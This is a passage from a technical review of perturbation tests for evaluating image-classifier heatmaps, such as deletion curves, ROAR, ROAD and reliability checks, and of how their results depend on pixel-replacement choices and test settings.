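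Ten years later, Li and Ting (2025) wrote in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* that feature attribution still lacked a formal problem definition, and they proposed one. Under their definition, an attribution is a score for how much a feature's value influences the prediction, and it is valid only if the method computes it from unaltered data drawn from the distribution the classifier was trained for. Methods that generate artificial inputs, such as LIME and the usual approximations of SHAP, fail this requirement.

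Their definition restricts how a method may compute an attribution but leaves "influence" undefined, so two methods can meet it and still produce different attributions. Their own method, DFAX, scores each feature separately. It estimates how common the feature's value is among examples that the classifier gives the same label, then subtracts how common the value is among all other examples.

Suppose a classifier sees two-pixel pictures, where each pixel is black or white, and answers "yes" if exactly one pixel is black. If all four possible pictures are equally common, each pixel is black in half of the "yes" pictures and half of the "no" pictures, so DFAX gives both pixels a relevance of zero. But changing either pixel in a "yes" picture turns the answer into "no", so a test that switches a pixel between black and white would treat both as decisive. The two approaches use different ideas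 of relevance, and there is no shared definition to decide between them.

Feature removal also lacks a single definition. Sarpong and Commey list three common ways to define the score when some features are absent: replacing them with fixed reference values, averaging over values drawn from a reference distribution, or averaging over the values that are likely given the features still present. These can produce different attributions for the same prediction. A reviewer who asked for a proof in 2015 would first have had to choose among such definitions.

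The field was also small, so there were few specialists to object. Nauta and colleagues searched twelve major conferences for papers that introduced, applied or evaluated explanation methods, and found only five from 2014 and three from 2015.

These reasons excuse the lack of a proof better than the lack of an empirical check. Even without a general definition of relevance, researchers could have trained a network on artificial pictures with a planted cue, made one heatmap that marked the cue and another that marked something else, and checked whether the test scored the first one higher.

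### The test as a definition

Arguably, the test never needed a proof. Mineralogists rank minerals on the Mohs scale by checking which ones scratch which. Nobody has to prove that scratching measures hardness, because on this scale hardness means resistance to scratching. Similarly, a region's relevance could be defined as how far the score falls when a stated kind of replacement covers the region. Philosophers call this an operational definition. Samek and colleagues came close to giving one, but they called their statement about relevance an assumption.

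This is a serious defence. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on choices about references or perturbations, so the test isn't unusual in this. The defence also fits Fong and Vedaldi's view of an explanation as a rule that predicts how the classifier will respond.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) aims, according to its subtitle, to optimise the area under the insertion and deletion curves. Searching directly for the heatmap with the best score makes sense if the score defines relevance, because that heatmap is then the best one.

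But the defence turns one property into many, because every replacement value and patch size defines a different kind of relevance. *MambaLIFT* beat an adaptation of LRP when pixels were replaced with the mean colour, but had no clear lead when they were blurred instead. On the operational reading, both results are correct and neither shows which method is better in general. To pick a general winner, one would have to argue that some kinds of replacement matter more than others, and the definition gives no basis for that ranking.

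Defending the test this way also means giving up the claim that it shows how the classifier handled the original picture. Samek and colleagues said in their abstract that LRP better explained "what made a DNN arrive at a particular classification decision". If relevance means only the effect of replacing pixels with static, the test does not show whether the same pixels produced the original decision.

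Defining a region's relevance as the fall in the score when that region is covered even makes the heatmap partly unnecessary, because one can measure the fall directly by covering each region in turn. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, this would take roughly 600 runs of the network per picture, or several times that to average over different samples of noise. An attribution method would then be useful only as a faster approximation of the direct measurement.

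Most of the field doesn't seem to accept these concessions. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) defines faithfulness as how well an explanation reflects the model's true decision-making process. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes the 2015 tests and their relatives as approximations for when the true explanation is unknown. Authors who call the test an approximation should still give readers some evidence that it is a good one.

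### How common the test became

The most useful count comes from Nauta and colleagues, who reviewed 361 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method. They listed the papers that used each kind of automatic evaluation. Some totals from their lists are below. A paper can be counted in more than one row.

| Evaluation | Papers out of 361 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with the explanation that people expect, including object boxes | 62 |
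| Size of the explanation | 39 |
| Removing or adding features one after another | 31 |
| Artificial data with a known answer | 18 |
| Keeping only the features in the explanation | 16 |
| Removing one feature at a time and comparing the change with its score | 10 |
| Removing all the important features at once | 6 |
| Randomising the network's weights | 5 |

Of the 361 papers, 55 (15%) used at least one of the four kinds of evaluation that remove or keep features. This share understates how common such evaluations were for heatmaps, because the total includes papers on decision rules, text and other explanations that have no pixels to rank. Nauta and colleagues add that authors who removed features step by step often cited Samek and colleagues or the DeepLIFT paper.

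Comparison with people's expectations was still more common, even though both Samek and colleagues and Petsiuk and colleagues had argued against it. It remains in use. For example, *Playing the network backward*, which has authors at the Berlin institute where several of the LRP researchers worked, reports in its abstract that its new method had the best localisation.

Many authors used no measurement. Of the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, 33% offered only examples, 58% included some quantitative evaluation and 22% had a user study. Examples became less common over the period and quantitative evaluation slightly more common, while the share of papers with a user study stayed at around 20%.

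Dembinsky and colleagues instead counted papers that proposed a new evaluation metric or a variant of an old one. They found 362 and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. The group of metrics that remove features in the order given by an explanation had 75 references, the second most after comparison with annotated or artificial data (119). So dozens of research groups had modified the test instead of adopting an existing version, which suggests that it was popular but never became one fixed procedure.

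The test has also spread beyond classification. *Explaining What Machines See* calls deletion one of the most important and widely used metrics in explainable AI, and describes a version for object detectors, which draw boxes around objects as well as naming them. The score is the overlap between the boxes found before and after pixels are removed, multiplied by the ratio of the new confidence to the old. If the boxes overlap by 0.6 and the confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is 0.2. A heatmap is rated better if this score drops sharply.

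The tests were still in routine use in 2026, and not only in *MambaLIFT*. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* describes insertion and deletion as common practice in the field. It scores each heatmap by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, and uses two kinds of pixel replacement because earlier work had found the curves sensitive to such settings. These papers do not show what share of current research relies on the tests.

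### Calls for rigour

Researchers were asking for better evidence while the tests spread. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim divided evaluations into three levels. As Nauta and colleagues summarise them, the most demanding has experts do a real task, the next has lay people do a simplified one, and the least demanding replaces people with a computed proxy. Perturbation tests belong to the least demanding level.

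This scheme gave automatic tests a recognised place, but Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such proxies worked best once user studies had shown that people could interpret the kind of model in question. Those studies test human understanding, so they wouldn't show that a perturbation test measures faithfulness. People may understand which pixels a heatmap marks as important and still have no way of knowing whether the model relied on them.

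According to Nauta and colleagues, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos complained in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020) that researchers too often assume an explanation is faithful, and that the lack of quantitative evaluation was holding the field back. Leavitt and Morcos also warned that unverified intuition can mislead, and asked for specific hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

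Complaints about missing numbers may have made perturbation tests more popular, because an author could answer them by running a deletion test. But the idea that a steep deletion curve indicates a faithful heatmap was itself an unverified intuition. To meet Leavitt and Morcos's standard, its defenders would have to say what result would count against it, such as a heatmap known to be wrong scoring better than a correct one.

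## Does the score fall because the pixels mattered or because the image became unnatural?

Removing pixels can make an image unlike those the model was trained on, which may lower the score by itself. A steep deletion curve can therefore have a cause unrelated to the heatmap. Perturbation tests treat a falling score as a sign that the removed pixels mattered, but the size of the fall doesn't show how much they mattered.

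Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, credit this objection to Dabkowski and Gal and to Fong and Vedaldi. They add that the test breaks a basic assumption of machine learning, that a model is used on the same kind of data it was trained on. An unnatural image can also produce a high score. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, cite a digit classifier that was 91% confident of its label for a picture of pure noise.

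### What a random order controls for

Removing pixels in a random order also makes the picture unnatural, so it can serve as a baseline for the heatmap. If both orders do the same amount of incidental damage, any extra fall in the score under the heatmap's order should come from which pixels were removed. Both orders replace the same number of pixels with the same value, but they arrange the holes differently. A random order leaves isolated dots all over the picture, while a smooth heatmap such as Grad-CAM's leaves one solid blob.

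Suppose the blob lowers the score by 6 points, 5 from removing evidence and 1 from making the image look odd. The random dots lower it by 7 points, but only 2 of those come from removing evidence and the other 5 come from making the image look odd. The heatmap then scores worse than random selection, even though the pixels it highlighted contained more of the evidence.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* compared six attribution methods with a random order of pixel removal, using VGG-16 on ImageNet pictures and removing up to about 18% of the pixels. At first, the score fell faster under the random order than under Grad-CAM's, but the gap shrank as more pixels were removed. The three best methods (gradients, deconvolution and guided backpropagation) all remove isolated pixels, as the random order does, while Grad-CAM and the other two remove adjacent pixels.

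A follow-up experiment combined the two kinds of removal by taking the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and removing them in random order. This lowered the score faster than either Grad-CAM's own order or a fully random one. The advantage was greatest when about half of the chosen pixels were gone. It vanished once they were all gone, because the holes had merged into the same blob that Grad-CAM's order produces. So the score seems to depend on both where the holes are and how isolated they are. The study acknowledges that it couldn't change one without changing the other. Scattered holes might also reach more of the evidence than a small blob does.

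### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and looked at which labels ResNet-50 gave the altered pictures. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which processes a picture by sliding small filters across it. The paper calls the errors caused by the missing patches missingness bias.

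One of their photographs shows a flatworm. ResNet-50 labelled the intact photograph correctly, but when patches were missing it chose "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were gone. The network seems to have responded to the pattern of black squares. Randomly removing half of each picture shifted its predictions across the whole sample towards a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton".

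The label also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first, even though losing those patches should hardly matter. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the predicted labels were largely unrelated to the original ones, judging by how close the labels are in a dictionary of concepts.

They then ran a removal test on LIME heatmaps, counting how often the label changed as the top-ranked patches disappeared. They compared four heatmaps of each picture:

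- one made for the ResNet-50 under test
- one made for another ResNet-50, trained from a different random start
- one made for a different type of network
- a random one.

All four changed ResNet-50's labels at about the same rate. Jain and colleagues blame the test, arguing that the damage from the black patches outweighed the importance of what they covered. But LIME also blacks out patches to build its heatmaps, so the heatmaps may have been poor too. When Jain and colleagues made LIME heatmaps with eight different replacement colours, the top patches for ResNet-50 agreed between colours hardly more than randomly chosen patches would. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the test.

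### ROAR

Hooker and colleagues wanted to keep the removal but make the altered pictures normal for the network. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original pictures, and compute a heatmap for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour of the dataset.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
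4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. Lower accuracy counts in the heatmap's favour.
5. Repeat the training five times and average the results, then do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

The new network was trained throughout on images with average-coloured holes, so the holes' unnatural look shouldn't cause errors. If it still does badly, the removed pixels probably held information needed for the task.

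ResNet-50 labelled 76.68% of the original ImageNet pictures correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the label, and the original network failed mainly because the altered pictures were unlike those it had been trained on.

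They tested 18 versions of the attribution methods on ImageNet and two smaller datasets, Birdsnap (birds) and Food-101 (dishes). The table shows accuracy in per cent after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed.

| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original pictures) | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
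| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than chance, and worse than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. SmoothGrad-Squared did far better. It computes a heatmap for each of 15 noisy copies of the picture, squares the values and averages them. VarGrad, which uses the variance of the heatmaps instead, did about as well.

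Two details weaken the main claim that popular methods are no better than chance. Hooker and colleagues write that the three basic methods did worse than the random order at every level of removal, but in their own figures guided backpropagation did slightly better at 10% removal on all three collections. They also ranked pixels by signed values, so pixels with large negative values came last. When they squared the values first, which ranks pixels by magnitude alone, the basic methods did slightly better than the random order.

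### Replies to ROAR

The most serious objection to retraining is that the retrained network is not the network being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but answer that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

Hooker and colleagues' own artificial example shows why this answer isn't enough. Only four of its 16 features carry information about the label. They ranked the features in what should be the worst order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so a wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. Hooker and colleagues take this as evidence for ROAR, their retraining method.

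But the original model probably did use the uninformative features. Every feature in the example contains a share of the same random disturbance, and a linear model can use one feature to subtract the disturbance from another. Suppose there are two features, u = z + η and v = η, where z determines the label and η is the disturbance. The label can't be predicted from v alone, but the rule u − v recovers z exactly and depends on both features, so a heatmap of this rule should mark v. In the 16-feature data, a retrained model can cancel the disturbance using only the four informative features, so marking the others doesn't improve a heatmap's ROAR result. ROAR measures which features a new model would need. At least some of the fast fall without retraining came from removing features the original model used.

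Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a heatmap's ROAR score can improve even as the heatmap loses all its information about the model. In their example, a picture has two independent pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals pixel 1. A heatmap marks pixel 1 for some models and pixel 2 for others. When it marks pixel 2, ROAR removes that pixel, and the heatmap scores badly because the retrained network can still predict the label from pixel 1. If the heatmap is changed to mark pixel 1 for every model, ROAR always removes the pixel that determines the label, so the heatmap gets the best possible score despite no longer depending on the model.

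Redundant pixels are another problem. If two parts of a picture carry the same information, a retrained network can use either, so accuracy may not fall until both are removed. Hooker and colleagues accept this and recommend looking for a sudden drop as more pixels are removed, but the drop can come very late. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, and for integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a relative of SHAP, accuracy held until 70% of the pixels had been removed. These heatmaps may have been poor, or they may have identified important pixels whose information was also in the pixels that remained.

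Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues altered their collections in 540 ways, including versions that kept the top pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 trainings. Few groups have the resources for this. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three trainings each, or 120 in total, and used CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have taken too long. The 2021 paper used CIFAR-10 for the same reason.

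### Information in the shape of the holes

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a classifier that detects whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good heatmap marks the object, so ROAR cuts it out. The retrained network then uses the hole's position to classify every picture correctly. Accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR rates the heatmap as useless.

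If the test removes the least relevant pixels first, a useless heatmap can get a perfect score by ranking pixels so that removal starts at the top of the picture for one class and at the bottom for the other.

Rong and colleagues describe the leak using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask (the map of which pixels are missing) and x′ the altered picture. Then

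I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is everything the altered picture reveals about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The terms on the right are:

- I(x′; C | M), what the picture reveals to someone who already knows the mask. This is what the test should measure.
- I(C; M), what the mask reveals by itself.
- I(C; M | x′), what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the altered picture.

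In the left-or-right example, with both sides equally common, the mask provides 1 bit of information, enough to determine the class. Once the object is gone, the rest of the picture adds nothing more. If the hole is plain grey, the picture shows where the mask is, so the last term is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the filling hid the hole completely, the last term would be 1 and the total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

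Rong and colleagues also give limits on the accuracy of the best possible classifier for two equally common classes. Its accuracy is 100% with 1 bit of information about the class, 50% with 0 bits, and between 75% and about 89% with half a bit.

To measure the leak, they trained a network on the masks alone, without the pixel values of the CIFAR-10 pictures. With masks from one version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. A second small network could identify almost perfectly which pixels had been replaced with a fixed colour. ROAR scores on CIFAR-10 could therefore depend heavily on the shapes of the masks.

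Rong and colleagues extend this criticism to the DeepLIFT and RISE tests, but it is less convincing there. Those tests use the original classifier, which could not have learned which holes go with which class. A hole's shape may still affect its prediction, as when ResNet-50 predicted crossword puzzles, but this is missingness bias, not leaked information about the true class.

### ROAD

To make the missing pixels hard to detect, Rong and colleagues use a method they call noisy linear imputation. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. When some neighbours are also missing, the researchers solve the equations for all the missing pixels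 together. They then add a little random noise so that a network can't detect the replaced pixels by checking for exact averages.

They found that retraining then hardly changed the ranking of the eight heatmap methods they compared, so they dropped the retraining step. The resulting test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), took 33 seconds to evaluate one method on CIFAR-10, compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

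The table gives rank correlations between versions of the test. A value of 1 means that two versions rank the methods identically, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

| Versions compared | Fixed colour, CIFAR-10 | Neighbour average, CIFAR-10 | Fixed colour, Food-101 | Neighbour average, Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| MoRF and LeRF, neither retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
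| Retrained and not retrained, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Retrained and not retrained, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The results on both collections support skipping retraining. However, the agreement between removal orders did not extend to Food-101, where ROAD's two orders gave unrelated rankings (a correlation of −0.03) and a fixed colour gave closer agreement (0.32). Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and note that the curves lay close together, so small differences could change the ranking. They also argue that the two orders may measure different qualities of a heatmap and needn't agree perfectly.

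Even if the ranking is stable, the altered pictures may not be normal inputs for the network. One test measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures after half their pixels were replaced in the order given by a smoothed version of integrated gradients. GAN filling replaces pixels with the output of a network trained to produce realistic content.

| Replacement | Retrained | Not retrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
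| Fixed colour | 74.95% | 14.67% | 60.28 |
| Neighbour average with noise | 67.52% | 45.63% | 21.89 |
| GAN filling | 70.72% | 66.55% | 4.17 |

Filling in pixels with neighbour averages removed most of the difference but left about 22 points. Some of this may come from the unnaturalness that ROAD was supposed to eliminate. But retraining also lets a network make better use of the remaining evidence, so the difference doesn't measure unnaturalness alone.

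### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

Neither ROAR nor ROAD fixes the problem with the random order. Song and colleagues compared two random ways of removing pixels from photographs of birds, then retrained the network. With half the pixels gone, accuracy was 70.99% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28.15% when they formed a single rectangle. Neither method used any knowledge of the network, yet the rectangle would have scored as a far better explanation.

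These figures also help explain why scattered holes at first lowered VGG-16's score more than removing Grad-CAM's blob did. Scattered holes remove relatively little information, because a network that has learned to expect them can use the neighbouring pixels. The early fall under the random order therefore probably happened mostly because the images had become unnatural, although the figures come from different networks and photographs.

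The shape of the holes could also explain part of SmoothGrad-Squared's success. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. The random order they used for comparison also removed scattered pixels. A fairer comparison would have included removing solid regions of similar size in random places.

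Song and colleagues then blurred existing heatmaps before running the tests. Blurring uses no knowledge of the network or the picture, so it can't add information about how the network decides. It improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. The same effect had appeared on a smaller scale in the 2021 CIFAR-10 study, where smoothing the study's own heatmaps brought their ROAR results close to Grad-CAM's.

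The better scores after blurring are weaker evidence against the tests than the random rectangles are. Blurring can't add information, but it can make a noisy heatmap more accurate, just as averaging several poor measurements can improve an estimate. Some of the blurred heatmaps may therefore have scored better because they were more accurate.

### Inpainting and other realistic replacements

Inpainting programs can make the altered images look less strange by filling the holes with realistic content that fits the surroundings. Rong and colleagues tried this with a GAN and found that its fillings were the hardest to detect. In the CIFAR-10 table above, the GAN also left the smallest difference between retrained and original networks.

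They still recommended neighbour averages. The GAN needs its own training and tuning, and it sometimes invented features, such as new patterns on a dog's body. With 90% of the pixels missing, it produced visible artefacts. Qiu and colleagues add that a picture can look realistic to people and still be off-manifold for the classifier.

A good filling model can also restore the missing evidence. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by their faces and a heatmap correctly marks the face. When the test removes the face, the filling model may use the rest of the dog's body to paint in another one. The score then hardly changes, and the heatmap gets no credit. If the heatmap had marked the whole dog, the model might have filled the gap with grass, and the score would have fallen. Inpainting therefore tests for evidence that can't be reconstructed from the rest of the picture, which is not the same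 as the evidence the classifier used.

The CIFAR-10 figures are consistent with this risk. Networks retrained on GAN-filled pictures were about 3 points more accurate than networks retrained on pictures filled with neighbour averages, so the GAN may have restored some evidence about the class. The mask could also have revealed more about the class in the GAN-filled pictures, but this seems less likely because the filled regions were harder to detect in them.

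Qiu and colleagues propose correcting the score rather than changing how pixels are replaced. They estimate how normal each altered picture is for the classifier, on a scale from 0 (no more normal than a fully grey picture) to 1 (as normal as the original), and multiply the class probability by this number. A probability of 0.8 on a picture rated 0.5 becomes 0.4. This can correct a score that is too high, such as the digit classifier's score on the picture of noise, but not one that has fallen too far, because multiplying by a number below 1 lowers it further.

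*What Pixels Are Enough?* combines two kinds of filling while it searches for a heatmap. One is a heavily blurred copy of the picture, which preserves its layout. The other is a copy with warped shapes and changed colours, meant to stop the search from relying on textures and colours that survive the blur. This is a sensible guard against leftover evidence, but it is part of an attribution method, and the paper doesn't use it to measure how much a picture's unnaturalness affects deletion scores.

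### Removing patches without replacing them

With a vision transformer (ViT), a tester can remove parts of an image without replacing them. A ViT cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. It processes the tokens as a set, so the tester can leave some out.

Jain and colleagues did this with a small ViT and found much less missingness bias. The ViT kept its original label even when large parts of the picture were gone, and when the label did change, the new one was usually related to the old one. Leaving out half of the patches didn't shift its predictions towards mazes or crossword puzzles.

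The removal test also ranked the heatmaps in the expected order. Removing patches in the order given by the LIME heatmap for this ViT changed its labels fastest, followed by the heatmap for a second ViT trained from a different random start. The ResNet-50 heatmap and a random one had little effect. Retraining the ViT with half of its patches missing barely changed the results, so the test could use the original network without retraining.

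Retraining ResNet-50 in the same way also made its own heatmap perform best, which supports the idea that unfamiliar black patches had caused much of the problem. But this gave Jain and colleagues a heatmap for the retrained model, not the original.

Leaving out tokens also has limits. A tester can only remove whole patches, so the test can't compare pixels within a patch. The remaining tokens still encode their positions, so a ViT could in principle infer the shape of the removed region, and a ViT trained with missing tokens might learn to use that shape.

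More recent evidence for this approach is thin. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows several partly masked pictures that ViTs label correctly when they leave out the masked tokens, while ResNet-50 gives plausible but wrong labels. The paper presents these as illustrations and doesn't count how often this happens. Convolutional networks are also still in use, and *What Pixels Are Enough?* tests its heatmaps on a modern one, ConvNeXt, as well as on ViTs. ConvNeXt can't skip part of a picture, so testing it still requires a value to replace the masked pixels.

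## Do versions of the test agree, and what happens when methods are tuned to win it?

Nobody has found a replacement value that suits every picture and every network, so research groups use different ones. The resulting versions of the test often rank attribution methods differently, so which method wins can depend on the settings.

Psychologists call a test valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. A test can be reliable without being valid, like bathroom scales that always show 5 kg too much, but an unreliable test can't be valid. Without a true heatmap, researchers can't directly check whether a perturbation test is valid, but they can check whether it is reliable. A reliable test should rank methods in much the same way on different pictures, with different replacement values and in both removal orders.

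### Reliability checks borrowed from psychology

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, ran these checks on a small network that labelled 86% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. They compared gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input (for this network the same as a simple form of LRP), SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (a method related to LRP) and an edge detector, which does not use the network. On all 10,000 test pictures they computed AOPC in both removal orders, replacing up to 100 single pixels, about a tenth of the picture, with either the mean colour or random colours. They computed a third score by changing one pixel at a time and correlating the fall in the output with the pixel's value in the heatmap.

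Their first check treats each picture as an examiner who ranks the methods, and asks whether the examiners agree. The statistic is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ.

Dₒ is the disagreement between the rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The AOPC values in the table are for 100 steps.

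| Score | Mean colour | Random colours | Mean colour, no edge detector | Random colours, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, MoRF | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, LeRF | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Even the best value, 0.48, means that the rankings from different pictures differed about half as much as random rankings would. That value is also partly due to the edge detector, which ranked low fairly consistently under MoRF.

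When alpha is low, the method with the best average may not give the best heatmap for the next picture, which matters to a doctor looking at one scan. A low alpha doesn't make the average over 10,000 pictures unreliable, and most of the averages had very narrow confidence intervals. Some of the disagreement may also be genuine, since there is no reason one method should be best on every picture.

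The second check is whether a picture that scores high with one method also scores high with the others. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation. The average correlation between pairs of methods ranged from 0.13 for the one-pixel score to 0.67 for MoRF. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses the same check and argues that scores should be consistent in this way because the network is the same for every method. But a useless test could easily meet this requirement. A test that ignored the heatmap and measured only how easily each picture loses its label would get a perfect correlation.

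The third check compares different scores for the same heatmaps. The correlation between MoRF with the mean colour and MoRF with random colours was between 0.57 and 0.77, depending on the method. Between MoRF and LeRF it ranged from 0.11 to 0.77, which Tomsett and colleagues take as a sign that the two orders don't measure the same thing. The problem may be worse if they correlated the raw values, because a good heatmap should have a high AOPC under MoRF and a low one under LeRF, so agreement would give a negative correlation. A positive one would mean that the classifier's score drops quickly for some pictures in either order, whatever the heatmap.

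The average rankings also changed with the settings. Under MoRF, the gradient multiplied by the input came first with the mean colour, and SHAP came first with random colours. LeRF gave the same ranking with both replacement values, roughly the reverse of the MoRF ranking. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, even though the test is meant to measure faithfulness to the network and the edge detector doesn't use the network. SHAP came third and the gradient multiplied by the input came last.

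Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons for the reversal. First, edge-like heatmaps give low values to large areas of plain colour, and painting those areas with the mean colour removes little information. Painting along an edge with the mean colour doesn't remove the edge either, so the same heatmaps do worse under MoRF. Second, SHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input give negative values to some pixels, marking them as evidence against the class, and LeRF removes those first. The network was more than 99% confident about 59% of the pictures, so removing this evidence could hardly raise its confidence. On the 1,600 pictures where its confidence was at most 80%, these methods did beat a random order under LeRF.

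Tomsett and colleagues tested only one small network on one dataset, and they present their results as proof that the scores can be unreliable, not that they always are. They recommend that anyone using such a score repeat the checks on their own network and data.

### Combining the two removal orders

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) address the same disagreement in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. Replacement values now range from the mean colour to inpainting, and a ranking obtained with one may not hold with another. They combine MoRF and LeRF in one measure and report that this made the rankings consistent across 40 ways of replacing pixels. Rong and colleagues had also started from conflicting rankings, but concentrated on making the replaced pixels harder to detect.

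To see why combining the orders can help, suppose heatmap A is scattered and heatmap B is smooth, and that A's holes lower the classifier's score by 3 points just because they look strange, while B's lower it by 1 point.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall under MoRF | 2 from lost evidence + 3 = 5 | 3 from lost evidence + 1 = 4 |
| Fall under LeRF | 1 from lost evidence + 3 = 4 | 1 from lost evidence + 1 = 2 |
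| MoRF fall minus LeRF fall | 1 | 2 |

A does better on MoRF because its score falls further, and B does better on LeRF because its score falls less. Subtracting one fall from the other cancels the effect of the strange holes and leaves only the effect of the lost evidence, on which B does better.

The cancellation is exact only if the holes do the same damage in both orders, and they may not. With a smooth heatmap, MoRF cuts a hole in the middle of the object, while LeRF leaves the object on a plain background. Consistent rankings also show only that the test is reliable. All 40 versions could agree because they share a fault, such as a bias toward heatmaps of a certain shape.

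### Choosing settings to favour a method

When versions of the test disagree, an author can pick the one that suits a new method. Wickstrøm and colleagues measured how much freedom this gives. They collected settings that researchers commonly use, which made 18 combinations: three sizes of removal step, three replacement values (blur and two kinds of noise), and heatmap values either rescaled or left alone. For each of three methods (LRP, a gradient heatmap and KernelSHAP, an approximation of SHAP), they searched for the combination that gave it the greatest advantage over the other two.

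On PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of small chest X-rays, any of the three could win. Lower scores are better.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (standard settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

A reader who saw only one row would have no reason to suspect it, because every setting in it has precedents in the literature. But the search didn't always succeed. On 100 ImageNet pictures, the gradient stayed first whichever method the search favoured, although the settings chosen for KernelSHAP cut the gradient's lead from 3.79 points under the standard settings to less than half a point.

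Wickstrøm and colleagues also searched for the settings that gave each method its best score in isolation. LRP's score on handwritten digits improved from 25.20 to 7.86, but much of that improvement probably comes from how the score is calculated. The scores appear to be areas summed over the removal steps rather than averaged, so taking fewer steps lowers the score. For a digit of 784 pixels, removing 56 pixels at a time instead of 28 cuts the number of steps from 28 to 14, which would halve the area even if the heatmap and the curve stayed the same. The X-ray table doesn't have this problem, because the three methods in each row share the same settings.

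As a remedy, they propose the Mean Resilience Rank. The tester runs every combination of settings, ranks the methods under each one from 0 (best) upwards, divides each rank by the number of methods and averages the results. Across all four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41. The standard deviations for KernelSHAP and the gradient were about 0.3, so the small gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is weak evidence that LRP is better.

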